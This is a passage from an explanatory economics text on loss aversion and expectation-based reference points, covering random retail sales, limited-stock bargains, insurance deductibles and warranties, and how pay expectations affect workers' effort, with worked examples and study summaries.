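Buyers must also believe that the shop will hold its sales. Once they expect to buy, the shop would rather cancel the sales and charge the regular price every day. Buyers who foresaw this would plan not to buy, and they could keep to that plan at a steady price of $29. Heidhues and Kőszegi therefore assume that the firm commits to its mix of prices, and suggest that a patient firm could do so by building a reputation. The firm has a strong incentive to break this commitment. According to *Advertising Content when Consumers are Loss Averse* (Karle, 2012), a seller can charge 1.5 times the price buyers expected without losing any who planned to buy, if they know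 what the product is worth to them but see its price only on arrival.

### Would it work in a real shop?

Competition can prevent a shop from using this strategy. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that if two identical shops announce their prices before customers decide which one to visit, both will charge a single price equal to their cost. A shop that announced a mix of prices that harmed its customers would lose them to the other shop.

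Competition from an inferior product weakens the strategy but does not eliminate it. Suppose customers can always get a plain lamp, worth $8 to them, for $4. The first shop can then use the strategy only on the extra $12 that its own lamp is worth, and its regular price falls from about $29 to about $22.

Customers must also be able to see the price easily. If finding it out takes more than $10 worth of time and trouble, they can plan never to look, and the shop goes back to a fixed price. If it takes only a little effort, the shop can still draw them in with a small chance of getting the lamp free. Random sales should therefore suit supermarkets, where shoppers walk past the shelf anyway. Some countries ban selling below cost, which could also stop the strategy. If the lamp cost the shop $15, the shop could not charge $10 and would have to keep the price at $20.

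The largest simplification is that the shop knows exactly what the lamp is worth to every customer. In reality, some customers would value it at $50 and gladly pay $29. Heidhues and Kőszegi found that some customers with lower valuations would still be better off never buying, but the strategy no longer harms everyone.

The model's price pattern resembles that of supermarkets, where prices change every two or three weeks, usually by dropping and then returning to a regular price that changes about once a year. Sale prices make up about 30% of supermarket price observations, not far from the model's 38%. The model fits the size of the discounts less well. Temporary price changes average 22% of the regular price, while with λ = 3 the model implies discounts of at least 45%. Weaker loss aversion would imply smaller discounts.

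Other theories explain sales without loss aversion. A shop may cut its price now and then to reach people who won't pay the regular price. Rival shops may vary their prices unpredictably because only some customers compare prices. Shoppers also stock up during sales, which helps explain why some products sell much more then, whereas in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model customers buy just as much at the regular price. Unlike its rivals, their theory implies that a shop makes more profit at the regular price than during a sale. Researchers could test this, but in 2014 Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no systematic evidence on it.

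Evidence on how buyers react to price changes is mixed. In *Loss Aversion in Post-Sale Purchases of Consumer Products and Their Substitutes*, Ray, Camerer and Shum (2015) used data from an online hardware retailer to study how sales of similar products changed when a discount on one product ended. If customers feel the return to the regular price as a loss, some should switch to a substitute, and stockpiling could not easily explain that switching. The data were consistent with loss aversion, especially among less experienced customers. But this is the comparison effect, which limits what a shop can charge after a sale. Heidhues and Kőszegi also cite a study in which mail-order customers who had recently paid a high price for an item were less likely to order again if they later saw it at a deep discount.

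Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung (2022), in *Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences*, tested the comparison effect with sellers. They gave participants a mug and told them they had a 90% chance of having to sell it at a fixed price, A$0.10 for one group and A$6 for the other. Otherwise, participants could state the lowest price they would accept. Those who expected A$6 should have asked for less, because keeping the mug would feel like losing the money. They asked for A$0.79 to A$2.06 less, depending on the method of calculation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

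Rutledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wenner (2015) in which buyers' behaviour fitted a rival theory better. Under that theory, people are disappointed when the price is higher than the other price they might have faced. If so, a chance of paying $10 would make $26 look like a bad deal, and random sales would make customers less willing to pay the regular price.

### Bargains that run out

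A shop can create this kind of uncertainty even with fixed prices, by limiting its stock. Rosato (2016), in *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers*, analyses a monopoly that sells two similar products. It offers a few units of one at a very low price and charges a high price for the other. He calls them the bargain and the rip-off.

In one of his examples, applied here to televisions, a shop can sell two sets. The better set is worth $600 to every customer and costs the shop $360. The other is worth $400 and costs $200. If the shop had to stock enough for everyone, it would sell only the better set, at $600, for a profit of $240 per customer. The shop could instead advertise the better set at $300, with enough stock for a quarter of its customers, and price the other at $600.

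Customers can't plan to refuse a television worth $600 to them when it is priced at $300. But if they plan to buy only that bargain, they have a 75% chance of going home with nothing after hoping to get it. Planning to buy whichever set is left is just as good for them, even though it means a 75% chance of paying $600 for a television worth $400. If the shop charged more than $600 for that set, this plan would be worse than planning to buy only the bargain. The shop loses $60 on each bargain and makes $400 on each of the other sets, so its average profit rises to $285. Customers pay $75 more on average than their televisions are worth. With gain-loss utility included, their average utility is about −$260, compared with zero if they had stayed at home.

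Customers miss the better of two products more when it runs out, so a store that discounts it can charge more for the substitute. A sale at the American chain Best Buy looks similar. On Black Friday in 2011, it offered a 50-inch Panasonic television with a high-resolution screen for $599.99, and a lower-resolution 50-inch Panasonic for $799.99. According to Rosato's 2012 version of *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers*, the better set had cost $1,000 since March, and the other had cost $649.99 until Best Buy raised its price two weeks before the sale. The advertisement limited the $599.99 offer to warehouse stock and ruled out rain checks, which are promises to sell the item at the same price later.

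In the studies that Rosato reviews, between 30% and 80% of customers were willing to buy a substitute in the same store when a product was out of stock. They were more willing if the missing product had been on sale or if the shop had announced limited supplies. This fits his theory, but customers may also buy a substitute just to avoid another trip. In one study, a grocery store removed some products from its shelves. Of the customers who reported a missing product, 40% bought a substitute and 49% went to another shop. Two other supermarkets were within four minutes' walk, whereas the customers in Rosato's model have no other shop to go to.

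Rosato's scheme also requires customers to trust that the shop will sell the bargain to some of them. Once they have arrived, the shop would rather tell them all that the bargain has sold out, and if they expected this, they would not come. The FTC's *Guides Against Bait Advertising* allow a shop to advertise an item that is in short supply, as long as it says so clearly. Rosato argues that this rule gives shops the credibility they need. The disclosure doesn't protect customers in his model, because they already know the odds and the scheme works anyway. He suggests making shops issue rain checks instead, and contrasts the American rule with a German one that required enough stock for two days' demand.

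The case for such a rule is weaker if customers value the products differently. Limited bargains still raise the shop's profit, but they also bring in people who would not have bought at the ordinary price. Some customers lose and others may gain, so Rosato can't say whether the overall effect is good or bad.

### Advertising that leaves out the details

A customer may know a product's price and be sure it is in stock, but not know how well it will suit them. Karle and Schumacher (2017), in *Advertising and attachment*, show that a monopoly selling to loss-averse customers does best by giving the same information to people who will turn out to value the product differently. Karle's 2012 paper describes a simple form of such advertising, which lets people work out only whether they value the product at more than a certain amount, which is lower than the price.

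Suppose shoppers value a coat at multiples of $10 from $0 to $90, with equal numbers of shoppers at each value. They learn their value when they try it on. If they instead learned their exact value from advertising beforehand, the shop's best price would be $50. Half of the shoppers would buy, bringing in an average of $25 per shopper.

Now suppose the advertising tells people only whether the coat is worth at least $30 to them, and the shop charges $45. Seven in ten learn that it is. They expect a coat worth $60 on average, and plan to buy it. One of them tries it on and finds that it is worth only $30. With η = 1 and λ = 3, their utility is:

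buy: 30 − 45 − 3 × 30 = −105

leave: 45 − 3 × 60 = −135

They buy it, although it is worth $15 less to them than they pay. They are disappointed with the coat, but would feel worse without one. All seven buy, and the shop's revenue rises to $31.50 per shopper. Before they visit the shop, these seven would be better off by about $8 each, on average, planning never to buy. They can't keep to that plan, because anyone who found the coat was worth $90 to them would buy it at $45.

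Nothing in the advertisement is false. The shop gains because people become attached to the coat before they know the details, and Karle finds that full information would create no attachment. He points out that advertisements for cars, furniture and electronics usually give only some of the information. That is weak support for the theory, since a short advertisement could hardly give all of it. The theory suggests that buyers can easily protect themselves by looking up the details some time before going to the shop.

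### When loss aversion makes prices steadier or lower

Firms can also lose from their customers' loss aversion. If people expect to pay $20 for a lamp, a dollar more hurts them about twice as much as a dollar less pleases them. A price increase therefore drives away more customers than an equal cut attracts. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2008) showed that this asymmetry can lead competing firms to charge the same price for different products, and Spiegler (2012) found that it can also make firms slow to change prices when costs change. The 2014 model is partly consistent with this work, since its regular price stays fixed while its sale prices vary.

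Competition can also push prices down. In *Competition under Consumer Loss Aversion*, Karle and Peitz consider rival firms whose customers see the prices before they know which product they prefer. A customer who might pay $15 at one shop or $20 at another will feel the $20 as a loss, which helps the cheaper shop. Karle notes that price competition can then be fiercer than it would be without loss aversion, particularly when one firm is much stronger than the other. Because fully informed customers behave as if they had no loss aversion, firms in that position may want to tell customers everything about their products early, while a monopoly has the opposite incentive.

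Airlines and concert promoters often sell tickets at a discount to people who don't yet know whether they will want to go. *Selling in Advance to Loss Averse Consumers* concludes that loss aversion weakens competition over prices but strengthens competition over these early discounts. Loss aversion also makes information policy harder to judge, because if a regulator helps people learn more before the early sale, fewer of them buy uninformed when firms compete, but more do under a monopoly.

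Sometimes a firm profits by removing uncertainty. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite work by Herweg and Mierendorff (2013), who argue that loss aversion can explain why flat-rate contracts are so common. Suppose a phone customer who pays by the minute gets a bill of $20 in three months out of four and $60 in the other. The average is $30, but with η = 1 and λ = 3 the customer dislikes the variation as much as paying another $15 a month, so they would pay up to $45 for a flat rate. If they make the same calls either way, a flat rate of $40 earns the company $10 a month more and leaves the customer $5 better off by their own preferences.

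## Low deductibles and extended warranties sold at high prices, 2003 to 2026

Insurance also replaces an uncertain bill with a fixed one, and for small risks people often pay several times the average cost of the risk. One way is to choose a low deductible, which is the part of a claim that the customer pays. With a $500 deductible, the insurer pays $300 of an $800 claim. Another way is to buy an extended warranty, which covers repairs to a product such as a washing machine after the manufacturer's guarantee ends.

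### Paying $100 to avoid an average cost of $25

Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied 50,000 customers of a large home insurer, who could choose a deductible of $100, $250, $500 or $1,000. Those who chose $500 paid an average of $715 a year and could have had the $1,000 deductible for $615. About 5% of customers made a claim in a given year, so the lower deductible cost $100 more a year but saved them at most $25 on average.

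Over ten years, a customer with the higher deductible would save $1,000 in premiums and would end up worse off only if they made at least three claims. If each year brings an independent 5% chance of one claim, the chance of three or more is about 1%.

Economists usually explain insurance by saying that a dollar matters more to people when they have less money. This explains insuring against a house fire better than insuring against a $500 loss, which hardly changes most homeowners' wealth. A customer whose dislike of risk was just strong enough to justify the $500 deductible, and didn't vary with wealth, would refuse to bet $350 on a coin toss, however large the prize. Kőszegi and Rabin note that Sydnor's customers would need a coefficient of relative risk aversion, the standard measure, of over 100 to explain their choices this way. Studies of larger decisions, such as how much to work,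 give figures in single digits.

### Why an expected premium doesn't hurt

Loss aversion doesn't explain these choices if people measure losses from their current wealth. The premium and the deductible are then both losses, so the extra weight on losses cancels out and the most a customer would pay for the lower deductible is $25. Kőszegi and Rabin's 2007 paper on risk avoids this problem by using expectations as the reference point. A price that people planned to pay, such as an expected premium, doesn't feel like a loss, but an uncertain bill that turns out badly does.

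They use the example of someone who has a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. With η = 1 and λ = 3, their utility is:

| What they expected | Pay $55 | Take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No bill of any kind | −220 | −200 |
| To pay $55 | −55 | −90 |
| To take the risk | −115 | −100 |

A person who expected no bill counts either payment as a loss, so they take the risk, which costs less on average. A person who expected to pay $55 feels no loss when they pay it. Taking the risk would give them an even chance of paying $45 more than expected or $55 less, and the possible loss would matter more to them than the possible gain. In the last row, the person already expects that they may pay $100, so the risk troubles them less than a certain $55. At any premium between $50 and about $67, people carry out whichever plan they started with.

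Most customers commit to a policy long before they make a claim, so their choice becomes their reference point. In the example, the premium is therefore compared with the −100 in the last row, and a person would pay up to $100 to avoid a 50% chance of paying $100. This seems absurd, but Kőszegi and Rabin cite experiments by Gneezy, List and Wu (2006) in which people valued a risky option at less than its worst outcome.

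The same method gives the most that Sydnor's customers would pay to cut their deductible by $500. If μ (mu) is the chance of a claim, the limit is

500 × [μ + η(λ − 1)μ(1 − μ)] = 500 × [0.05 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.95] = $72.50.

This is nearly three times the average cost, but still less than the $100 customers paid. The formula also includes the pleasure of getting through the year without a claim, which people may hardly notice. Leaving that pleasure out raises the limit to about $96.

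Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied 23,894 employees of a large American firm, most of whom chose health plans with low deductibles. These employees paid more in extra premiums than the lower deductible could possibly save them, and the average employee could have saved $373 a year by switching. With η = 1 and λ = 3, loss aversion could justify this choice only for employees with a better than even chance of using up the whole deductible.

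### Loss aversion or exaggerated risks?

Customers may also treat a claim as more likely than it is. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2012), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, tested this explanation on 4,170 American households that had bought both car and home insurance from one company. They knew every price each household was offered for three kinds of cover, and they estimated each household's chance of a claim from more than a million yearly records.

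They first separated exaggerated risks from ordinary risk aversion, which was possible because the menus had more than two deductibles. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim would pay $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. If it would pay that much only because it treats the 5% chance as 10%, it would pay exactly half as much, $25, for the next cut from $500 to $250. If it judges the chance correctly but is risk-averse in the ordinary way, it would pay only $18.61 for the next cut, because the largest possible loss is already smaller.

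Barseghyan and colleagues found that households behaved as if a 2% chance of a claim were about 8% and a 10% chance about 16%. When the researchers accounted for this, their estimate of the households' ordinary risk aversion fell by 95%.

Loss aversion also makes people behave as if a claim were more likely, since the bracket in the deductible formula acts as an inflated probability. How much it inflates the probability varies with the risk. The last column below sets η(λ − 1) at about 1.28, so that loss aversion matches the households' behaviour for a 5% risk of a claim.

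| Real chance of a claim | Chance implied by households' choices | Chance implied by loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 21.6% |

The households acted as if every risk were about six percentage points higher than it was. Loss aversion would make them act as if each risk were roughly doubled, which is too small an increase for rare claims and too large for common ones, so no single value of η(λ − 1) fits all three rows.

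This is good evidence that loss aversion alone doesn't explain the choices, though loss aversion may still contribute. Barseghyan and colleagues couldn't measure how much, because many combinations of loss aversion and exaggerated risk fit the data equally well. They also couldn't tell whether customers overestimated their chance of a claim or knew the chance and gave it too much weight. Kőszegi and Rabin left such weighting out of their 2007 model for simplicity, and warned that some of the model's predictions about rare losses would therefore be wrong.

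Both explanations assume that customers consider the whole menu. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) casts doubt on this, using 7,736 households' choices of car insurance. Almost none chose a higher deductible for comprehensive cover, which pays for losses such as theft, than for collision cover. Standard models can explain this pattern if customers consider only some of the options, but not if they weigh them all. A customer who never looks at the $1,000 deductible may seem to exaggerate the risk.

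Low deductibles may also be easier to understand. Suppose a customer might need no repair, a $300 repair or an $800 repair. They would pay nothing, $300 or $500 with a $500 deductible, but only nothing or $300 with a $300 deductible. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) includes a model in which merging outcomes like this changes a policy's appeal, apart from the money it saves.

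Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people and used them in seventeen models, including expected utility, to predict each person's insurance choices. All the models predicted poorly, often worse than random guesses.

### Selling a warranty at the till

Loss aversion and exaggerated risks reinforce each other in raising what buyers will pay for a warranty. Suppose a $500 washing machine has a 5% chance of needing a $300 repair, so the expected repair cost is $15. A buyer who treats the 5% chance as 11% would pay up to $33 for a warranty. A buyer who judges the chance correctly but is loss-averse, with η = 1 and λ = 3, would pay up to $43.50. A buyer who is equally loss-averse and also treats the chance as 11% would pay up to about $92.

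The loss-averse buyers in this example have had time to get used to paying for the warranty. If the cashier instead mentions it unexpectedly, its price feels like a loss too, and a buyer who judges the risk correctly would then pay no more than $15. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory therefore implies that a shop should bring up the warranty early, perhaps while demonstrating the machine.

Shops have nonetheless often waited until the buyer is at the till to offer the warranty. One possible reason is that the value function flattens as losses grow, so an extra $80 hurts less on top of $500 than it would alone. The buyer is also likely to compare the $80 with the price of the machine. It would be more useful to compare it with the $15 average repair cost or another company's warranty, but no other company is competing for the sale at the till.

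The UK's Competition Commission gave weight to this last advantage in its 2003 inquiry, *Extended Warranties on Domestic Electrical Goods*, and concluded that the market was not competitive. Under an order that took effect in 2005, shops had to display the warranty's price beside the product, keep a quotation open for 30 days and let buyers cancel within 45 days for a full refund. The first two rules let people compare prices before deciding. The right to cancel probably helps buyers less, because keeping the warranty is the default once they have bought it. In 2012 the Office of Fair Trading still found too little competition, and three large retailers agreed to set up a price comparison website.

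Research on warranty buyers supports both loss aversion and misjudged failure rates as explanations for demand. In *Risk Preferences and Demand Drivers of Extended Warranties* (2015), Jindal used hypothetical choices about washing machines and found that loss aversion mattered more than ordinary risk aversion. In *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes* (2019), Abito and Salant attributed strong demand and high profits mainly to buyers' distorted beliefs about how often products fail. When they told people the real failure rates, people were willing to pay significantly less for warranties. They estimated that this information would help consumers more than extra competition would.

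### Does the seller create the expectation?

Home insurers probably do little to create the expectation they profit from, because mortgage lenders usually require insurance and people who renew each year already expect to pay a premium. But insurers can still choose which deductible to show first or make the default. In *Do People Have a Bias for Low-Deductible Insurance?*, Kunreuther and Pauly offered people a low-deductible and a high-deductible health plan in two rounds with the same risk and premiums. They found no strong preference for the low deductible, and 58% of participants kept the same plan when the default changed. The default could have influenced the rest, though some of them may have been undecided.

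A warranty seller has more influence, because many buyers haven't thought about repairs before they reach the shop. By talking about breakdowns, the seller can make a repair seem more likely and the warranty seem like a normal part of the price. Some sellers go further and use a pre-ticked box to add insurance to online orders.

Whether a high price for insurance exploits the buyer depends on how much the buyer's feelings about gains and losses should count. In the $55 example, the buyer pays $5 more than the average loss but has a utility of −55, compared with −100 for someone who expects to take the risk and takes it. The buyer has done well by their own preferences, unless another company would have insured them for less.

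Kőszegi and Rabin doubted that these feelings should count in full. People tend to consider one risk at a time, although a loss on one may soon cancel out a gain on another. They also underestimate how quickly they will get used to a change. In one of their examples, a person would pay $48 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100. If they also faced unavoidable risks of gaining or losing up to $1,000, and took those into account, they would pay 56 cents.

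Buyers can protect themselves by thinking about a possible repair alongside the rest of the year's unpredictable bills, or by putting the price of each warranty they decline into a repair fund. Publishing failure rates helps people who misjudge the risk, as in Abito and Salant's experiment, but would do little for someone who knows that the chance of a breakdown is 5% and still dreads the bill.

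## Pay expectations and effort: what employers can gain, 1997 to 2026

An employer helps set what workers expect to earn through its pay rates, bonus forecasts and past pay. If workers experience earning less than expected as a loss, they should work harder to avoid it and ease off once they have earned what they expected. Much of the evidence comes from taxi drivers, who can decide each day when to stop working.

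### Do drivers stop at a target?

A driver who stops work after earning $200 will work ten hours on a day that pays $20 an hour and eight on a day that pays $25, so the driver goes home earlier when driving pays more. Over the two days, the driver earns $400 in 18 hours. Working nine hours each day would have earned $405.

Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) found in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* that drivers worked fewer hours on better-paid days in two of three samples. Standard theory predicts longer hours on those days, since drivers can rest on slow ones. Among inexperienced drivers, a 10% rise in hourly earnings went with about 10% fewer hours, as would happen if they stopped at an exact daily earnings target.

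The economist Henry Farber disputed this. Hourly earnings are a day's income divided by hours worked, so a record that overstates the hours also understates hourly pay. Such errors make long days look badly paid even if nobody has a target. Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026), in *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, applied a similar method to sales records from Stockholm and found a strong negative relationship between pay and hours, but it shrank towards zero when they used the weather to correct for the error.

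Farber looked instead at whether drivers stopped after each trip. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he argued that hours worked should affect this decision much more than income, and found that they did. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), he found signs of an income target, but it varied greatly from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014) used records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked longer when pay was higher. New drivers who didn't were more likely to quit, and those who stayed soon learned to do so.

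### Expected and unexpected pay

Expectations could help explain why a driver's target varies from day to day, since a driver may expect to earn more on a Friday than on a Monday. Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, tested this with Farber's earlier data on 21 drivers and 584 shifts. They estimated each driver's targets from that driver's previous shifts on the same day of the week. They also included a target for hours, since working longer than expected can feel like a loss too. In the most detailed version of their model, passing the hours target raised the chance of stopping after a trip by about 16 percentage points, and passing the income target raised it by about 6.

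Drivers tended to continue until they had reached both their income target and their hours target. For example, a driver might expect to earn $200 in ten hours. At $25 an hour, they would earn $200 in eight hours but still drive for ten. At $16 an hour, they would have only $160 after ten hours, so they would drive another two and a half. Researchers who looked only at hours and pay would conclude that higher pay made this driver work less.

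Kőszegi and Rabin had already explained why an expected pay rise should have a different effect from a surprise. Suppose an afternoon's driving takes effort that the driver would pay $60 to avoid. A busy afternoon pays so well that they would always work, and a quiet one so badly that they would always stop. This afternoon turns out to be in between. If q is the chance they had given to a busy afternoon, then with η = 1 and λ = 3 the least they will work for is

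[60(2 − q) − (1 − q) × morning shortfall] ÷ (1 + q).

| Morning earnings | Expected chance of a busy afternoon | Lowest afternoon pay they will accept |
|---|---|---|
| As expected | 50% | $60 |
| $30 less than expected | 50% | $50 |
| $30 higher than usual, as expected | 50% | $60 |
| As expected | 80% | $40 |

After a disappointing morning, a driver will work the afternoon for less pay because the earnings make up a loss. An expected rise in morning pay raises the driver's target by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the midday decision to keep working or go home, though it makes the driver more likely to turn up for work. When drivers think a busy afternoon is likely, they expect both to work and to earn well, so going home feels worse.

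This distinction also affects how to read the Stockholm study's main experiment. Ekman and colleagues had 109 street-paper sellers watch a coin flip for a bonus of 25% on most of their sales that month. The winners sold more papers, which Ekman and colleagues interpret as evidence against income targets. But the sellers knew about the bonus in advance, so a target based on expectations would have risen with it. The losers also knew they would get the bonus a month later, and some may have saved their effort for that month.

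Unexpected earnings affect taxi drivers only briefly. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, analysed more than 170 million New York taxi trips. For a driver who had worked eight and a half hours, earning 10% more over the day raised the probability of stopping by 3%. If the extra money all came in the last hour, the probability rose by 10%, and if it came in the first four hours, it hardly changed. They estimated that the reference point adjusts to about 40% of a surprise within an hour and 90% within four. Drivers who keep working after a poor few hours may have more energy that day, which could explain part of this pattern.

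Some studies with less ambiguous surprises support the idea that workers have income targets. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* studied drivers in Singapore whose passengers failed to appear, and their responses fitted an income target. Dupas, Robinson and Saavedra (2020), in *Daily Grind*, found that Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers were more likely to stop once they had earned the cash they needed that day. Giving them cash at random had no effect, so the target seemed to apply only to money they had earned. Dupas and colleagues calculated that these drivers earned about 5% more than they would have without a target, so a target can help a worker who would otherwise stop too soon.

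### A fixed payment that made people work longer

In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2011), Abeler, Falk and colleagues changed workers' expectations directly. Students in Bonn counted the zeros in tables of 150 digits for up to an hour, at 20 cents a table. Before starting, each student chose one of two sealed envelopes. One contained a card for their earnings from the counting, and the other a card for a fixed sum, €3 for one group of 60 students and €7 for another. They opened the envelope only after they had stopped working.

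The fixed sum shouldn't affect someone who cares only about money and effort, because another table always has the same 50% chance of paying 20 cents. Yet when the fixed sum was €3, students worked for about 32 minutes and stopped after earning €7.37 on average. When it was €7, they worked for about 38 minutes and stopped after earning €9.22. In the €3 group, 15% stopped at exactly €3, compared with under 2% of the €7 group. In the €7 group, 17% stopped at exactly €7, compared with 3% of the €3 group.

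A student whose earnings equal the fixed sum can't be disappointed by either card. If w is the pay per table, the expected value of counting another one is

below the fixed sum: w ÷ 2 + η(λ − 1)w ÷ 4

above the fixed sum: w ÷ 2 − η(λ − 1)w ÷ 4.

With η = 1 and λ = 3, completing another table is worth 20 cents to a worker whose earnings are below the fixed sum and nothing to one whose earnings are above it, so nobody would keep working after reaching the fixed sum. Most of the €3 group kept working, which suggests that their loss aversion was weaker than in this example.

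Abeler and colleagues tested whether the students had stopped at €3 merely because they kept seeing the number. They changed the cards to "acquired earnings" and "acquired earnings plus 3 euros". The number appeared just as often, but stopping at €3 no longer prevented disappointment, and only 3% stopped there.

Later attempts to reproduce the effect have been disappointing. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated the study as one of 18 in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, and Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, describes it as "only weakly replicated" in a much larger sample. Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, found that effort did not rise steadily with expectations. Heffetz suspected that people needed time or repeated demonstrations to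 absorb new expectations, but his two effort experiments with such demonstrations did not clearly support the theory either. One possible reason is that people differ in how they weigh gains and losses, which Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, say can reverse the predicted response.

### What a higher expectation costs

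Even if the original result is right, an honest employer would have paid a lot for the extra work. The students with the higher fixed sum counted about nine more tables and cost an average of €2.93 more, €2 of which came from the fixed sum. Each extra table therefore cost about 32 cents, compared with 14 cents per table in the €3 group.

A dishonest employer would do better, because if it promised €7 but paid €3, the nine extra tables would cost only about 10 cents each. This would exploit the workers, who would have stopped earlier had they known the truth. But they would find out as soon as they opened the envelope, and would be less likely to believe the next promise.

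Unmet expectations can also reduce later effort. Suppose a manager expects a bonus of $10,000 and gets $9,000. With η = 1 and λ = 3, they feel as if they had expected $6,000 and got it. *Bonus Payments and Reference Point Violations* (Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner, 2015) studied managers at a multinational company. Those whose bonuses fell below the usual point of comparison were less satisfied and later performed worse. The effects tended to be weaker when managers didn't know how their bonus compared.

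*Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas 2006) studied pay disputes in New Jersey in which an arbitrator had to choose either the police union's offer or the employer's. In the months after the police lost, arrest rates were lower and reported crime was higher than after they won. The decline in arrest rates was larger when the award was further from what the union had asked for.

Taxi drivers who fall short work more, while these police officers worked less, probably because a driver can make up the shortfall by driving, but an officer on a fixed salary can't make it up by arresting more people. A field experiment in *Loss Aversion and Effort* (Fehr, Goette and Lienhard, 2013) supports the first part of this explanation. Some workers' progress towards a possible earnings target was randomly delayed, and the delayed workers tried harder if they were on piece rates, but not if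 they had a fixed wage. Loss aversion alone doesn't explain why the police did less. They may have been retaliating against pay they thought unfair.

### Bonuses that workers can lose

An employer can also try to make a bonus feel like something the worker already has. With η = 1 and λ = 3, losing money hurts twice as much as gaining the same amount pleases, so the same bonus should give the worker twice the incentive to meet the target.

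Framing a bonus as something workers can lose raises productivity much less in the field than in the laboratory. In *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, Hossain and List (2012) told some workers at a Chinese electronics factory that they had provisionally received a bonus and would lose it if they missed their target. This made teams about 1% more productive than offering them the same bonus as a reward. In *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, Ferraro and Tracy (2022) combined the available studies and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations in laboratories but only 0.02 in the field. They also found signs that laboratory studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

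A small effect makes sense if expectations set the reference point, because workers who know they have a 70% chance of ending up with the bonus expect the same thing whether the employer pays it before or after the work.

Many workers also seem to see the drawback of a bonus they can lose. In Ferraro and Tracy's experiment, most workers preferred the ordinary bonus, and productivity rose detectably only among the roughly 20% who preferred the one they could lose. An employer who imposed such a contract might therefore have to pay more to recruit people and get little extra work in return.

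Any uncertain bonus raises the same problem. Suppose a worker with η = 1 and λ = 3 considers a job with a 90% chance of a $1,000 bonus. The bonus costs the employer $900 on average, but the worker would give up only $720 of salary for it, because they foresee the disappointment of missing it. If the chance were 50%, they would give up no salary for it. The bonus is worth offering only if it produces enough extra effort to cover the difference.

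*Binary Payment Schemes* (Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk, 2010) uses loss aversion to explain why many employers pay a salary plus a single lump-sum bonus, even when they can measure performance in more detail. Each step in a pay scale gives workers another amount they may fail to reach. If loss aversion is the main reason workers dislike variable pay, the employer does best to put all the variable pay into the one step where each dollar produces the most effort relative to the disappointment it may cause.

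### Platforms that know each driver's usual earnings

In 2017 the New York Times reporter Noam Scheiber described the messages that Uber, the ride-hailing company, showed drivers who tried to log off. One told a driver that he was $10 short of earning $330 and asked whether he was sure he wanted to stop. The target carried no bonus, so it cost Uber nothing. Abeler and colleagues' test with the altered cards suggests that showing a number alone isn't enough, so such a message should work best if its target is close to what the driver already hoped to earn.

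A platform could estimate each driver's targets from past shifts, as Crawford and Meng did, because it has those records for every driver. If it also sets pay trip by trip, it could offer less to drivers who are behind their usual earnings. The driver in the earlier table would work the afternoon for $50 instead of $60 after a morning that fell $30 short.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any platform does this. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK, before and after an algorithm began to vary their pay. Afterwards, drivers earned less, Uber kept a larger share, and pay became harder to predict. These changes don't show that the algorithm used drivers' targets, and less predictable pay should make those targets vaguer.

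A platform may benefit from loss aversion without sending any messages. Ekman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Angrist and colleagues (2021) randomly varied the commission Uber drivers paid. Drivers worked more when they kept more of each fare, which is evidence against the idea that they work toward a fixed income target. But they were reluctant to replace the commission with a fixed fee, even when they would have earned more by doing so. Angrist and colleagues attributed this to fear of not earning back the fee in a bad week. If so, drivers were paying extra to avoid a possible loss, much like customers who choose low insurance deductibles.

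### When workers expect too little

As with Kőszegi's pessimist, low expectations at work can sustain themselves. Suvorov and van de Ven (2008), in *Goal Setting as a Self-Regulation Mechanism*, consider a task that takes effort now and pays later. Let c be the cost of the effort, v the reward, and β (beta) the weight a person gives to later rewards, which is below 1 if they are impatient. With η = 1 and λ = 3, both working and not working are personal equilibria if β lies between

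0.5c ÷ v and 2c ÷ v.

Suppose an employee can earn $100 next month for extra work that costs them the equivalent of $60 now, and β is 0.8.

| What they expected | Do the work | Don't do it |
|---|---|---|
| To do the work | 20 | −180 |
| Not to do it | −80 | 0 |

An employee who expected to do the work for $100 does it and is better off, but one who didn't expect the work turns it down, because the effort feels like a loss, the $100 feels like a gain, and losses weigh more than gains. Without loss aversion, both would do the work. An employer who persuaded the second employee in advance to expect the work would get more done and leave that employee better off, as long as the employer paid the $100.

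Suvorov and van de Ven mostly assume that people choose the best goal they can carry out, so they would avoid the low one. Psychologists have found that people often perform better when someone sets them a harder goal. In one experiment that Suvorov and van de Ven cite, people who had to find differences between lists of numbers did better with a challenging goal than with an easy one. But participants may have been obeying the experimenter, so it is hard to know whether the goal changed what they expected of themselves.

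## Do expectations really set the reference point? Experiments from 2011 to 2026

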